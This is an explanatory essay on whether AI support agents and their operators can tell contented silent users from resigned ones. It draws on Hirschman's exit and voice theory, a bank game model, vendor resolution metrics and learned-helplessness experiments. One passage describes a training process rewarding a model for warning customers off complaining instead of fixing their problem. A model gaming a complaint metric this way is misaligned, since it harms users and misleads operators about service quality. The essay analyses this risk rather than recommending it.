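# Can deployed AI systems tell contentment from resignation in the people they serve?

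## What silence from users can mean

Businesses and public agencies often judge an AI system by counting how many people object to it. A low count may reflect good service, but it may also mean that people dislike the service and no longer expect an objection to change it.

Suppose two customers of an online shop, Maria and Tom, each ask its AI support agent when a refund will arrive. The agent answers that refunds take up to ten days. Both type "ok, thanks" and close the window, leaving identical transcripts. Maria posted her parcel three days ago, so the answer satisfies her. Tom posted his five weeks ago. He explained this in two separate chats last week, got the ten-day answer each time, and did not bother to explain again today.

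Maria and Tom are invented, but operators do run into this problem. Intercom sells an AI agent called Fin that answers customers on behalf of other businesses. In *Is there a way to make FIN AI to not abruptly close*, a post on Intercom's user forum, aestandante (2026) complained that customers who reply "okay thanks" or "got it" may still have an open problem. An Intercom support employee replied that Fin can treat such a reply as confirmation and close the chat as resolved. The operator had already tried offering buttons, one labelled "I still have some questions", but the chat closed before customers could properly use them.

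### Four kinds of silence

Maria is contented. She is satisfied with the service and sees no reason to complain or leave, though she has working ways to do both. Tom is resigned. He is dissatisfied but keeps quiet because he expects that neither would help. In his theory of how people respond when an organisation serves them badly, the economist Albert Hirschman called leaving "exit" and called complaining, correcting, appealing or otherwise pressing for change "voice". Tom tried voice twice, then stopped. Psychologists use the term "learned helplessness" when people become passive after experiencing outcomes that their actions did not affect. Tom's two wasted chats hardly amount to that, but they are the same sort of experience.

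Two more customers get the same answer and type the same words. Ines believes the agent that her refund will arrive in ten days, but the shop has sent it to a card that expired in the spring, so she will never receive it. She is an unaware user, silent because she has not noticed that the system failed her. Paul is owed ninety cents and asked out of curiosity. He is indifferent, and would not bother to complain if the money never came.

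Research on why employees keep quiet at work makes some of the same distinctions. Van Dyne, Ang and Botero (2003), in *Conceptualizing Employee Silence and Employee Voice as Multidimensional Constructs*, separated acquiescent silence, which is close to Tom's, from silence meant to protect oneself and silence meant to protect others. Brinsfield (2013), in *Employee silence motives*, identified six motives, including "ineffectual" and "disengaged", which roughly fit Tom and Paul. Knoll et al. (2021) also treat resignation as a separate motive from fear. Fear can silence users too. A benefits claimant who worries that an appeal will draw a hostile review is as dissatisfied as Tom, but keeps quiet because she expects speaking up to harm her, not because she thinks it would change nothing.

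None of these motives explains Ines's silence, because she has no grievance to withhold. The sociology of law explains it better. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, by Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, divides the path to a dispute into naming (perceiving an injury), blaming (holding someone responsible for it) and claiming (demanding a remedy). Tom has named and blamed but given up on claiming, while Ines has not reached naming. *Disputing in Legal and Nonlegal Contexts* says that injuries at her stage "simply have no hope of being recorded". Both chats are invisible failures, conversations in which the AI failed and the user gave no overt sign of it.

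The shop's system should treat each customer differently. Maria needs nothing, and another "Did that help?" only wastes her time. Tom needs someone to trace his payment. A rating form is unlikely to get a response from him, because he has already explained the problem twice without getting help. Ines needs the agent or its operator to find the error and tell her about it. An easier complaints process wouldn't help her, because she sees nothing to complain about. The system can leave Paul alone, but an operator who counts his silence as praise will overrate the agent.

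### What reaches the record

The operator, meaning the business or agency that runs the system, sees these four people only through the channels it has set up, and silence shows up differently in each channel.

Ratings are the most familiar way for users to give feedback. Users of agents built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio can click a thumb up or down under each answer, and may get a survey when the session ends. Microsoft's *Analyze conversational agent effectiveness* explains that the survey score averages only the sessions in which users responded, so silent users don't affect it. Most users are silent because of participation inequality, the pattern in which a small, unrepresentative share of people supplies most of the feedback. Microsoft also uses AI to estimate the share of sampled sessions with negative sentiment, but this can miss a resigned user who types "ok, thanks", because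 those words aren't negative.

Users who complain tell the operator what went wrong. The complaint rate is the share of users who voice dissatisfaction through a channel the operator records, so it leaves out those who give up without complaining. Oregon's *User Feedback* (2026), part of the state's policy on AI use, asks for thumbs buttons, a list of faults to choose from and a comment box. It also says the system's owner should be able to promise that a human will see each flagged problem and that repeated problems will change the system. Users who doubt such a promise have a reason to stay silent even when they have these feedback tools.

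An appeal asks the operator to reverse a decision, such as a refused benefit. When nobody appeals, the decision stands, which can look like acceptance. NIST, the US standards agency, advises operators to analyse the rate of appeals and to measure how many people give feedback and how many know that they can. If nobody has heard of the appeal form, a lack of appeals isn't evidence that people accept the decisions.

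Escalation passes a conversation to a person. Microsoft separates escalations that the user requests from automatic ones, for instance after three failures at the same task. An automatic rule can escalate the chat of someone who would never have asked. Without such a rule, the silent user's chat is still counted as a success, and the seller may charge for it. Under Intercom's *Fin AI Agent resolutions*, the operator pays $0.99 for a resolution and nothing for an escalation because the customer asked for a human or showed frustration. Tom's "ok, thanks" makes his chat a confirmed resolution. If he had left without replying, it would have been an assumed resolution at the same price. Intercom charges even when a customer leaves because the answer frustrated them, unless Fin detects the frustration and hands the chat over.

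When a user leaves without replying, the label for the session depends on what the agent did last. Intercom counts a resolution if the customer leaves after its agent, Fin, has answered, but an abandoned chat if Fin's last message was a clarifying question. For its newer agents, Microsoft similarly counts a session that times out as an implied success unless the agent was still waiting for the user's input. An older Microsoft scheme, described in *Measuring copilot outcomes*, also records an implied success when the user ignores the closing question about whether the problem is solved. Some vendors report the weaker evidence separately. Zendesk's *Understanding the AI agents dashboard in analyst copilot EAP* lists a "verified" resolution rate, for which the company runs its own check, beside a "contained" rate, which requires only that the customer did not follow up.

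Repeat contacts can correct these records later. Intercom cancels the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help. Tom opened a new chat each time, so under that rule his earlier chats still count as resolved. A thread on the company's forum, *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026), raises the related case of people who return through another channel. A customer who gave up after the first attempt makes no second contact, so the record looks the same as if the problem had been solved.

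Continued use is the broadest signal, and a user who says nothing but keeps using a system still counts as active. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that the product is useful enough to come back to. That inference is reasonable when people have alternatives, but it is weaker for a claimant with only one benefits office, or for a customer if no other shop stocks the part he needs. Employers know this pattern as quiet quitting, which *Disaffection at Work* (2026) describes as staying in a job and meeting its basic requirements while mentally withdrawing from it.

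### One conversation and many

Whether an AI system can tell contentment from resignation is two questions, one about a model that has only a single conversation and one about an operator or training process that uses totals across many conversations. They have different evidence and can do different things with it.

The model has one person's words, perhaps with timing and history, and it can still act on them by asking a question or bringing in a human. But silence gives an observer little to go on, so Van Dyne and colleagues proposed that people misjudge the motives behind silence more often than the motives behind speaking up. Rules for reading conversations tend to settle what silence means by convention. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), which infers developers' satisfaction from their prompts to a coding assistant, can apply the label "Satisfied" to an expression such as "thanks!"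 or to a developer moving smoothly on to the next step. It also has a "Cannot Judge" label for thin evidence, which is arguably the right one for both Tom's and Maria's transcripts.

Nobody working with totals needs to judge Tom in particular. The operator wants to know how many silent users are dissatisfied, and a training process uses the pooled reactions of many users to change the model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a ChatGPT update trained with thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as one of the reward signals, the scores that training pushes a model to raise. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, describes turning users' responses into reward every few hours and lists fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages among the improvements. The number of such messages falls whether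 programmers have nothing to object to or have stopped objecting.

More data of the same kind does not remove the ambiguity. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, set out why. Let *n* be the number of conversations, *q* the share that users would rate satisfactory, *a* the chance that a satisfied user gives feedback and *b* the chance that a dissatisfied one does. The operator can then expect *n* × *q* × *a* thumbs up and *n* × (1 − *q*) × *b* thumbs down. That makes two observed counts and three unknowns, so many combinations of *q*, *a* and *b* fit the same data equally well. Two imaginary services with a thousand conversations each show how far apart the combinations can lie:

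| | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 800 | 400 |
| Thumbs up | 40 (1 in 20 of the satisfied) | 40 (1 in 10) |
| Dissatisfied users | 200 | 600 |
| Thumbs down | 40 (1 in 5 of the dissatisfied) | 40 (1 in 15) |
| Silent users | 920 | 920 |
| Silent and dissatisfied | 160 | 560 |

Both operators see forty thumbs up, forty thumbs down and 920 blanks. (Ines would count as satisfied in either service, since she would say so if anyone asked.) Morandi and Viswanathan estimate satisfaction from such counts using outside knowledge about how people use the buttons. By default, they assume that dissatisfied users respond about two and a half times as often as satisfied ones. This fits service A much better than service B, where dissatisfied users respond less often than satisfied ones, as one would expect if many of them had given up. An operator who relied on the default would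 therefore tend to conclude that either dashboard came from service A. Morandi and Viswanathan warn against using their defaults blindly and recommend checking the estimate against a small set of conversations that people have judged separately.

Estimating how many silent customers are resigned is a separate task from judging whether a particular customer is. An operator could do the first by phoning two hundred silent customers chosen at random, without learning whether Tom is resigned. A model might do the second by recognising from Tom's earlier chats that he has given up, while the monthly figures still list today's chat as a confirmed resolution.

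### What telling them apart requires

At either level, telling contentment from resignation requires a signal that differs between contented and resigned people who complain equally little. An angry message identifies a dissatisfied user, but that user has already complained, so a detector that catches only angry messages will miss everyone like Tom.

In a made-up example, 80 of 100 silent users are contented and 20 are resigned. If 60 per cent of each group sign off with "ok, thanks", the phrase picks out 48 contented users and 12 resigned ones. The ratio is still four to one, so the phrase doesn't help the operator tell the groups apart. An earlier chat about the same order is more useful if 5 per cent of the contented users and 60 per cent of the resigned ones had one. It picks out 4 contented users and 12 resigned ones, so a user with that history is three times as likely to be resigned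 as contented. But this signal still misses 8 of the 20 resigned users, and it wouldn't identify Ines, whose case only a check of the payment itself would reveal.

It is hard to measure how many silent users are resigned, because complaints can't be used to identify them. Later ratings reveal some of them. *What sentiment analysis can't see* (2026) gives examples of "masked dissatisfaction", in which a model classified cooperative customers as content and they then gave the lowest score. Identifying resigned users who never give feedback on their own requires questioning a random sample of users or tracking behaviour other than complaints. Cursor, for example, tracks whether the code its assistant writes stays in the user's project, which can show when a programmer deletes bad code without complaining.

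The political theorist Steven Lukes argued that power is most effective when it prevents conflict from arising at all, and that the people it excludes "may not express or even be conscious of their interests" (quoted in *Lukes on power*, 2010). If he is right, silence doesn't prove consent. But a critic who assumes every quiet customer is resigned, whatever the customer does next, has no better evidence than an operator who assumes they are all content. Lukes accepted that claims about people's unspoken interests must rest on hypotheses that evidence could refute. For the shop's customers, one such hypothesis is that if both are offered a person who can trace a payment today, Tom will accept and Maria will decline.

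## Theory: when dissatisfied people neither complain nor leave

Economists long had little reason to think about a customer like Tom, who has stopped complaining but still shops at the same place. In their models, a badly served buyer took his money elsewhere, and falling sales pushed the seller to improve. Political scientists studied votes and protests, and paid less attention to people who left. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), Albert Hirschman considered leaving and complaining together, asking how a firm, an association or a state finds out that its standards have slipped and recovers. He argued that managers can learn from both the people who leave and the people who complain, but that when leaving is easy, managers can lose the complaints they most need.

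### Hirschman's railway

Hirschman came across the problem in Nigeria, where he was studying development projects in the 1960s. The state railway ran badly even though trucks competed with it, including for peanuts, a bulky cargo carried some eight hundred miles from the north to the ports. He concluded that competition from the trucks had made the railway less likely to improve, contrary to the usual reasoning. The managers hardly worried about losing freight because they expected the treasury to cover their deficits. They might have responded to protest, but the shippers who would otherwise "raise hell" had moved their goods to the road.

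Exit can still work as a warning, and Hirschman thought it worked best when a firm had a mixture of what he called alert and inert customers. Alert customers notice a decline and leave, while inert ones stay because they haven't noticed or don't much mind. If every customer were alert, the firm might lose its income before it could fix the fault, and if every customer were inert, nobody at the firm would learn of the fault. With a mixture, the departures warn the firm, and payments from the remaining customers keep it running while it fixes the fault. Hirschman didn't need to ask what each inert customer felt, but an operator does, because Maria, Ines, Paul and Tom all look inert from the outside.

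Departures that warn an organization of a problem can also deprive it of the people whose complaints would have done the most good. Hirschman argued that a fall in quality may first drive away the people who value quality most, whereas a price rise first drives away those who barely thought the product worth buying. In his example, a public school declines, and the parents who care most about education, and can afford it, move their children to a private school. These parents would also have gone to meetings and pressed for changes, so the school loses its best critics while its budget hardly suffers.

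Customers can leave a firm without reducing its sales. Hirschman imagined an industry in which every firm sells a product with the same fault. Each firm loses disappointed customers to its rivals and gains disappointed customers from them, so its sales hold steady while buyers look for a better version that nobody makes.

This led Hirschman to describe a "lazy monopoly", whose managers would rather have a quiet life than maximize profit. They let customers leave, and are relieved when the most demanding ones do. Economists usually worry instead about monopolists who charge captive customers as much as they will pay. Hirschman's examples included electricity companies in developing countries, whose more demanding customers moved away or bought their own generators. Customers who could do neither suffered what he called "an oppression of the weak by the incompetent". He noted that Latin American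 rulers had long encouraged their opponents to go into exile for much the same reason.

A lazy monopoly that ran an AI agent would receive few complaints. The number would fall each time a demanding customer left, even though service was no better for those who stayed.

Hirschman used "loyalty" for an attachment that delays exit. It usually strengthens voice, since a member who doesn't want to leave has a reason to try to change things from within. He allowed that some loyal customers stay and say nothing, but pictured them as confident that things would soon improve. He also described members who, much like Ines, don't notice the decline, but Tom fits neither description.

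In a 1974 review of the book, the political theorist Brian Barry objected that a dissatisfied person makes two decisions, whether to leave and whether to speak up. A customer can do both, by complaining on the way out, or neither, which Barry called "silent non-exit".

Psychologists who studied unhappy couples and employees added neglect to Hirschman's list of responses. A neglectful partner or worker stays, but makes less effort, takes less interest and grows more negative. Loyalty in their scheme means waiting passively and hopefully for things to improve. Other researchers applied the enlarged scheme to local government services and urban schools. Dowding, John and colleagues later reviewed how scholars in different fields had extended Hirschman's argument.

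Users of AI may show neglect and still count as active users. A programmer who no longer trusts her coding assistant may keep the subscription but give it only trivial jobs. An office worker whose employer insists on a chatbot may paste in each question and ignore the answer.

Clark, Golder and Golder (2017), in *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, treat neglect as a form of exit, because the neglectful person changes her behaviour to make the best of a worse situation. They use "loyalty" for accepting the loss and carrying on as before, whatever the motive, so the term covers Tom. They see no reason to assume that people who do this feel optimism "as opposed to, say, resignation".

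### Three customers of one bank

Clark, Golder and Golder turned Hirschman's framework into a mathematical game, with defined moves and payoffs, between a citizen and a government that has taken something from her. The same structure fits a customer and a firm. Suppose a bank closes its telephone line and leaves customers with an AI agent that handles unusual problems badly. The line is worth 1 to a customer, and the bank gains 1 by withdrawing it from her. She can leave, complain, or stay and say nothing. If she complains, the bank either restores her access or ignores her. If it ignores her, she decides again whether to leave.

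Three quantities determine the outcome. *E* is what leaving is worth to her, where staying silently without the line is worth 0. *c* is the time and trouble of complaining, which she bears whether or not the complaint succeeds. *L* is what the bank gains by keeping her.

| What happens | Customer gets | Bank gets |
|---|---|---|
| She leaves at once | *E* | 1 |
| She stays and says nothing | 0 | 1 + *L* |
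| She complains and the bank gives way | 1 − *c* | *L* |
| She complains, the bank ignores her, she leaves | *E* − *c* | 1 |
| She complains, the bank ignores her, she stays | −*c* | 1 + *L* |

Solving such a game starts from the last move. A customer whom the bank has ignored has already lost *c*, so she leaves if *E* is above 0 and otherwise stays. The bank can foresee this. If she would stay, ignoring her brings it 1 + *L* and giving way brings only *L*, so it ignores her however much it values her custom. If she would leave, ignoring her brings 1 and giving way brings *L*, so it gives way only when *L* is greater than 1. The customer can foresee the bank's choice, so she complains only if it would give way and if 1 − *c*, her gain from a successful complaint, is at least *E*.

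If complaining reduces a customer's payoff by 0.3 and the bank values each customer at 2, three customers who differ only in their exit payoffs will behave in three different ways.

| *E* | Payoff from leaving at once | Payoff from complaining | Payoff from silence | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0 | Complains and gets the line back |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0 | Leaves without complaining |
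| −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.3 | 0 | Stays and says nothing |

The customer at 0.4 has a tolerable alternative, so the bank takes her complaint seriously. The customer at 0.8 has found a rival almost as good as her old bank used to be. The bank would give way if she complained, but complaining isn't worth her trouble. The customer at −0.2 perhaps has a mortgage that would be expensive to move. The bank would get 3 by ignoring her and 2 by giving way, so a complaint would lower her payoff by 0.3 without changing what the bank does.

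All three have lost the same service, but only the second-best placed of them complains. Even she would leave without complaining if the bank valued her at less than 1, because it would then prefer to lose her.

Clark, Golder and Golder conclude that whether citizens complain is not a straightforward sign of what they want, because silent citizens may be either contented or resigned. In their game-theoretic model, staying loyal is the best choice for a person who cannot leave, although Hirschman had called it "less rational" than leaving or complaining.

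They also describe a longer version in which the government first decides whether to take anything, and complaints hurt it as well. To apply this version to the bank with the same numbers, suppose the bank can withdraw the telephone line from one customer at a time. It keeps the line for the customer at 0.4, who would complain and force it to back down, and for the customer at 0.8, who would close an account worth 2 to the bank when withdrawing the line gains it only 1. It withdraws the line from the customer at −0.2. None of the three complains, the first two because they have what they want and the third because she has no hope of getting it.

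So the most powerful and least powerful customers can have identical records. Clark, Golder and Golder illustrate quiet power with the Wallenbergs, a rich and influential Swedish family whose motto means "To be, not to be seen".

If an observer knows that the bank has withdrawn the line, and the customer stays and says nothing, the observer can infer that she lacks a worthwhile exit, under the game's assumptions. Similarly, an operator that checks its payment records for refunds that never arrived can learn something from those customers' silence that it couldn't learn by counting complaints. But it would still have to allow for customers like Ines, whom the game leaves out because its players always notice what they have lost.

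### The East German case

East Germany built the Berlin Wall in 1961 to keep in the workers its economy needed. From then until 1989, most of its citizens did what Clark, Golder and Golder call demonstrating loyalty. By the late 1980s, most observers thought the regime was stable and largely independent of popular support.

In May 1989 Hungary opened its border with Austria, which gave East Germans a way out. Later that year crowds filled the streets of Leipzig and East Berlin, and in November the government opened the Wall. In the game's terms, *E* had risen from negative to positive, so the protests could begin without any change in people's opinion of the regime. The regime's concession showed that *L* had been greater than 1, meaning that the regime had depended on its citizens even while it felt free to ignore them.

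Protest also became less risky that year because Moscow had signalled that it would not send troops to rescue its allies, and because each large march made the next one safer to join. The effect of exit therefore can't be separated from the effect of these changes. Either way, the earlier quiet had concealed a great deal of dissatisfaction. Hirschman had originally expected exit and voice to move in opposite directions, but in later work he accepted that the threat of exit can strengthen voice.

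### When leaving is costly

The game implies that people who cannot leave have no reason to speak up. Schoppa argues in *Taking Voice Seriously* that this leaves out half of Hirschman's insight, because being unable to leave can itself drive people to protest together.

He borrows the example of a dictator who wonders whether he can safely multiply the price of water by five. People need water and can't get it cheaper by moving somewhere nearby. A few protest, others see that they are not alone, and once enough have joined, protest becomes both safer and more likely to succeed. A person who could have bought water elsewhere would have had less reason to join. Slow exit also makes protest easier to organise, because neighbours who stay for years get to know and trust one another.

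Schoppa thinks the game misses this partly because its authors assume that the citizens have already solved the problem of acting together. They also give the government full information and make every gain for one side a loss for the other. A real ruler might double the price of water, watch the reaction and reverse the increase at the first signs of trouble. Early protest then works by giving the ruler information, long before anyone can threaten to bring the government down.

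On his account, an organisation responds best when leaving is either very easy or almost impossible. Across a wide range in between, people have just enough choice to keep them from organising, but too little for their departures to force an improvement. He suspects that many public services with a handful of competing providers fall into that range. His curve, like the game, is a theoretical proposal, and he calls for experiments and observational studies to test it.

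Both accounts are relevant to AI services, but collective protest requires people to discover that they share a problem. Customers usually deal with an AI support agent in private chats. A thousand people may get the same wrong answer, and each may take it for bad luck. Unless they talk to each other, being unable to leave gives them a common grievance but not the collective protest that Schoppa has in mind.

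The disagreement also comes from different assumptions about why the service got worse. Hirschman mostly had in mind accidental lapses that managers would want to correct if they knew about them. Clark, Golder and Golder assume that the government took the benefit on purpose and would like to keep it. If an AI agent misreads a refund policy, that is an accidental lapse, and one clear complaint may be enough to get it fixed. Using an agent to save money on human staff is closer to taking a benefit on purpose, because the company already knows what customers have lost and profits from it.

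A customer often can't tell which of these she faces. Let *p* be her estimate of the chance that a complaint will succeed. If it fails, she can still leave or stay, whichever is better. With *c* still at 0.3, a customer with no worthwhile exit should complain if *p* is above 0.3. For a customer with an exit worth 0.4, success is worth only 0.6 more than leaving, so she should complain only if *p* is above 0.5. For a customer with an exit worth 0.8, success adds only 0.2, which is less than *c*, so she should leave whatever *p* is.

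This calculation is consistent with both views. If the chance that a complaint succeeds is fixed, a better exit option weakens the reason to complain, as Hirschman originally held. But that chance may itself depend on the exit option, as Clark, Golder and Golder hold, because an organisation that profits from people's loss gives way only to those who might leave.

In these terms, a resigned customer has lost something and thinks *p* is too low to make complaining worthwhile, though she may be wrong. Two useless chats lowered Tom's estimate, but a third might have reached someone who could trace his payment.

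In the basic game nobody complains in vain, because the players know one another's payoffs. Clark, Golder and Golder can explain failed complaints like Tom's only by making the citizen unsure how much the government needs her. They suggest that much everyday protest comes from people who overestimate how much the government values their loyalty, or how credible their threat to leave is. If that also holds for customers, some of the people in a complaint log complained because they hadn't yet learned, as the silent ones had, that the company wouldn't respond.

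### What a complaint rate measures

An operator doesn't observe *E*, *c* or *p*. It observes a number of complaints. Let *d* be the share of users who are dissatisfied and *v* the share of dissatisfied users who complain. If satisfied users never complain, then

complaint rate = *d* × *v*.

Suppose two services have 1,000 users each. In one, 50 users are dissatisfied and 40 per cent of them complain. In the other, 400 are dissatisfied and 5 per cent of them complain. Both operators receive 20 complaints and report a complaint rate of 2 per cent.

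The difference lies among the 980 users who said nothing. A share *d*(1 − *v*) of all users is dissatisfied and silent, and a share 1 − *dv* is silent for any reason, so the rate of dissatisfaction among the silent is

*d*(1 − *v*) / (1 − *dv*).

This comes to 30 out of 980 (about 3 per cent) in the service with 50 dissatisfied users, and 380 out of 980 (about 39 per cent) in the service with 400.

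If 2 per cent of users complain, at least 2 per cent are dissatisfied. But the complaint rate sets no useful upper limit on dissatisfaction, because a service that everyone disliked would also have a complaint rate of 2 per cent if only one user in fifty complained. This is a simpler version of Morandi and Viswanathan's problem with thumbs up and thumbs down. Here one count depends on two unknowns, the share of users who are dissatisfied and the share of those who complain.

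An outside estimate of *v* would solve it, since *d* equals the complaint rate divided by *v*. Researchers have estimated *v* in the field for various goods and services, but an operator who borrows one of these figures has to be careful, because halving *v* doubles the estimated share of dissatisfied users. At a complaint rate of 2 per cent, a *v* of 20 per cent implies that one user in ten is dissatisfied, while a *v* of 10 per cent implies one in five. In theory, *v* should also vary between services, because it depends on how much trouble it is to complain, where else users can go and what happened to their last complaint.

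The same arithmetic applies when a model reads a single conversation. Suppose the user says nothing critical, and the model's only other information is which of the two services it is working in. In the service where 40 per cent of dissatisfied users complain, silence lowers the chance that this user is dissatisfied from 5 per cent to about 3. In the service where only 5 per cent of them do, it lowers the chance from 40 per cent to about 39. Where dissatisfied people hardly ever complain, silence is almost no evidence of satisfaction, so a model would do better to start from the operator's best estimate of *d* and look for other signs.

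Trends in the complaint rate can mislead as much as single readings. Suppose the share of users who are dissatisfied doubles from 10 to 20 per cent over a year, while the share of dissatisfied users who complain falls from 30 to 10 per cent. The complaint rate drops from 3 to 2 per cent of all users, and a manager who sees only that figure will think the service has improved.

The two changes may well have a common cause. An operator that ignores complaints leaves faults unrepaired, which raises *d*, and teaches users that complaining is useless, which lowers *v*.

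The ambiguity matters more when someone tries to reduce complaints. An operator may set a target for complaints, or a training process may reward a model for receiving fewer. Either can halve the complaint rate in several ways. In the table below, a service starts with 1,000 users, of whom 200 are dissatisfied, and one in ten of the dissatisfied users complains.

| | Users | Dissatisfied | Complaints | Complaint rate | Dissatisfied and silent |
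|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000 | 200 | 20 | 2% | 180 |
| Operator repairs half the failures | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 1% | 90 |
| Complaining becomes harder | 1,000 | 200 | 10 | 1% | 190 |
| 111 dissatisfied users leave | 889 | 89 | 9 | 1% | 80 |

Repairing the failures reduces *d*, which is presumably what the operator wanted. Making complaints harder reduces *v*. The operator could hide the form, add steps to it or stop answering, and some real services have lowered *v* in such ways. A training process can also lower *v* without anyone intending it. Suppose a model tries two replies to customers with late refunds. One gets the payment traced, and the other warns that opening a new case will send them to the back of the queue. If both replies cut complaints by the same amount, they earn the same reward. The warning probably also takes less work, since nobody has to trace anything.

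Driving dissatisfied users out removes them from the sample. The last row of the table looks almost as good as the row with the repairs, and has even fewer silent dissatisfied users, because the calculation no longer includes the 111 people who left. An operator who also watches how many customers stay might notice, but might not if new customers replace the old ones, as in Hirschman's industry of equally faulty products. A public agency might even count the departures as a saving.

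In the table, the 111 users who leave are a cross-section of the dissatisfied. Hirschman expected the most demanding to leave first, in which case complaints would fall much faster. In the service with 400 dissatisfied users, only 20 complain. If only those 20 close their accounts, the complaint rate drops to zero, but 380 of the remaining 980 users are still dissatisfied.

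## Experiments: what people do when their actions have no effect

A customer deciding whether to complain bases much of her estimate of *p*, the chance that complaining will work, on what happened last time. Psychologists began studying this kind of learning in the 1960s. They exposed animals, and later students, to something unpleasant that the subjects could not stop. Then they gave the same subjects a new problem that could be solved, and watched whether they tried.

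### Dogs that could have escaped

In *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*, Seligman and Maier (1967) tested three groups of eight dogs. They strapped each dog in the first two groups into a hammock, with a panel on either side of its head, and gave it 64 electric shocks through the hind feet. Dogs in the first group could end a shock by pressing a panel. For the second group the panels did nothing, and each shock lasted as long as the first group's average for that trial. The third group got no shocks at this stage. The next day every dog had ten trials in a box with two compartments, where it could end or avoid a shock by jumping a shoulder-high barrier.

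| Treatment on the first day | Average failures to escape, out of ten | Dogs that failed at least nine times |
|---|---|---|
| Shocks the dog could end | 2.63 | 0 of 8 |
| Same shocks, panels did nothing | 7.25 | 6 of 8 |
| No shocks | 2.25 | 1 of 8 |

If Seligman and Maier had compared only the second and third groups, they couldn't have known whether the dogs were passive because they had been hurt or because they had been unable to stop it. But the first group received as much shock as the second, and the next day it escaped about as well as the dogs that had never been shocked. The two shocked groups differed only in whether pressing the panel worked, so the second group's passivity came from being unable to stop the shocks. Comparing Tom with Maria leaves the cause unclear, because Tom has had both worse service and useless conversations. His proper match would be a customer who waited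 just as long for a refund but whose messages got results.

The dogs with useless panels typically stopped pressing them after about thirty shocks. In the box, some of them jumped the barrier and ended the shock, but then went back to sitting through the next one. Seligman and Maier suggested that the earlier lesson had kept them from connecting the jump with the relief. In *Alleviation of Learned Helplessness in the Dog*, Seligman, Maier and Geer (1968) got passive dogs to escape the shock only by repeatedly forcing them to make the response that worked. If customers are at all like these dogs, one successful complaint may not be enough to start them complaining again.

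In a second experiment, Seligman and Maier let some dogs learn to escape shocks in the box before strapping them into the hammock. These dogs pressed the useless panels more than inexperienced dogs did, and they still escaped when returned to the box. Dogs whose first shocks in the box had been inescapable were not protected, so earlier success made the difference rather than familiarity with the box. Psychologists call this protection immunisation.

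### Students and loud noise

Hiroto (1974), in *Locus of Control and Learned Helplessness*, adapted the dog experiments for 96 psychology students, using a loud tone instead of shocks. Two thirds of the students heard recorded instructions saying they could do something to stop the tone. Half of these students had a button that stopped it, and the other half had a button that did nothing. The remaining third skipped this stage. Everyone then had 18 trials with a new device, on which sliding a knob to the correct side stopped the tone or prevented it. Students whose button had done nothing failed to stop the tone on more than half of the trials, compared with 13 per cent for those whose button had worked and 11 per cent for those who had skipped the first stage.

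Unlike Seligman and Maier, Hiroto did not match the groups for exposure. Students whose button did nothing heard five seconds of noise each time, while those whose button worked heard 1.4 seconds on average, so the extra noise might have caused some of the difference in results. Both groups rated the noise about equally unpleasant, which makes this less likely.

Before the test, he also told half of the students that stopping the tone was a guessing game whose solution he controlled, and the other half that it depended on their skill. Those who expected a guessing game were slower in the later trials and prevented fewer tones, but they didn't fail to stop the tone more often. People can apparently form a low estimate of *p* from what they are told as well as from experience. A customer who has read online that nobody at the shop ever answers may not try contacting it herself.

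Hiroto and Seligman (1975), in *Generality of Learned Helplessness in Man*, matched the noise exactly and tested whether helplessness would spread from one kind of task to another. They ran four experiments with 24 students each. Some students got a button that did nothing, and others got puzzles with no right answer, in which the experimenter called their guesses correct or incorrect on a fixed schedule. The students then tried either to stop a noise or to solve twenty anagrams, all of which had solutions.

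Students who had worked on the impossible puzzles were worse at stopping the noise, and students who had sat through the unstoppable noise were generally worse at anagrams. The effect of impossible puzzles on anagrams, which seems the easiest to produce, was not significant at first. Hiroto and Seligman found a significant effect when they repeated the experiment with new students and four impossible puzzles instead of three. Each group had only eight students, so this is weak evidence that the fourth puzzle made the difference.

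The students knew that both tasks belonged to the same experiment, and Hiroto and Seligman wrote that they didn't know whether any of the helplessness persisted outside the laboratory. If it does, customers whom one operator ignored might stay silent after they switch to a competitor.

On their questionnaire, students who had faced impossible puzzles or unstoppable noise rated that stage as much more frustrating (4.5) than students who could succeed did (2.2). An observer who saw only how little they did in the second task might have thought they didn't mind the noise. They did not report trying any less hard than the others, however, so asking customers whether they are frustrated might identify resigned people who would be missed by asking "have you given up?"

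### How people explain a failure

The original theory barely explained why one person gives up on a single task and another gives up on almost everything. Abramson, Seligman and Teasdale (1978), in *Learned helplessness in humans*, proposed that the difference depends on how people explain their failure. They may blame themselves or something outside them, expect the cause to last or to pass, and think it affects many situations or only one.

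Tom could explain his two wasted chats in several ways. If he thinks the agent has no access to parcel records, he will stop asking it about parcels but might still phone the shop. If he thinks companies never listen, he won't phone either, and may not complain to the next shop. If he thinks he explains things badly, he might keep quiet even with a competent human agent. If he thinks the system was down that week, he will probably try again. His "ok, thanks" is compatible with all four explanations, but only the last leaves him likely to complain to the agent again. Giving him a phone number would help more if he holds the first belief than if he holds the second.

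### Passivity as the default

In 2016, after decades of research on the brains of rats, Maier and Seligman reversed the central claim of their theory, which was that animals learn to be passive when they have no control. *From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) sets out the evidence. Prolonged shock strongly activates brainstem cells that release serotonin, and this makes a rat passive without any learning. If the rat can end the shock by turning a wheel, it learns that it has control, because circuits in its prefrontal cortex detect this and reduce the activity of those cells.

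Researchers tested this by manipulating the prefrontal cortex. When they silenced it, rats still learned to turn the wheel to end the shocks, but later they were as passive as rats that had never had control. When the researchers activated it in rats whose wheels did nothing, those rats later escaped normally.

The original theory would lead one to look for silent customers like Tom, who tried twice and stopped. If something similar to the revised theory holds for people, a badly served customer may never have complained, because nothing has taught her that complaining works. She need not have decided that it is useless. A model that searched earlier chats for failed complaints would find Tom but miss her.

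The revision also suggests that a customer's silence is better evidence of contentment if she has spoken up before and it worked than if she has never tried. For example, a customer who once got the agent to correct her address knows that speaking up can work.

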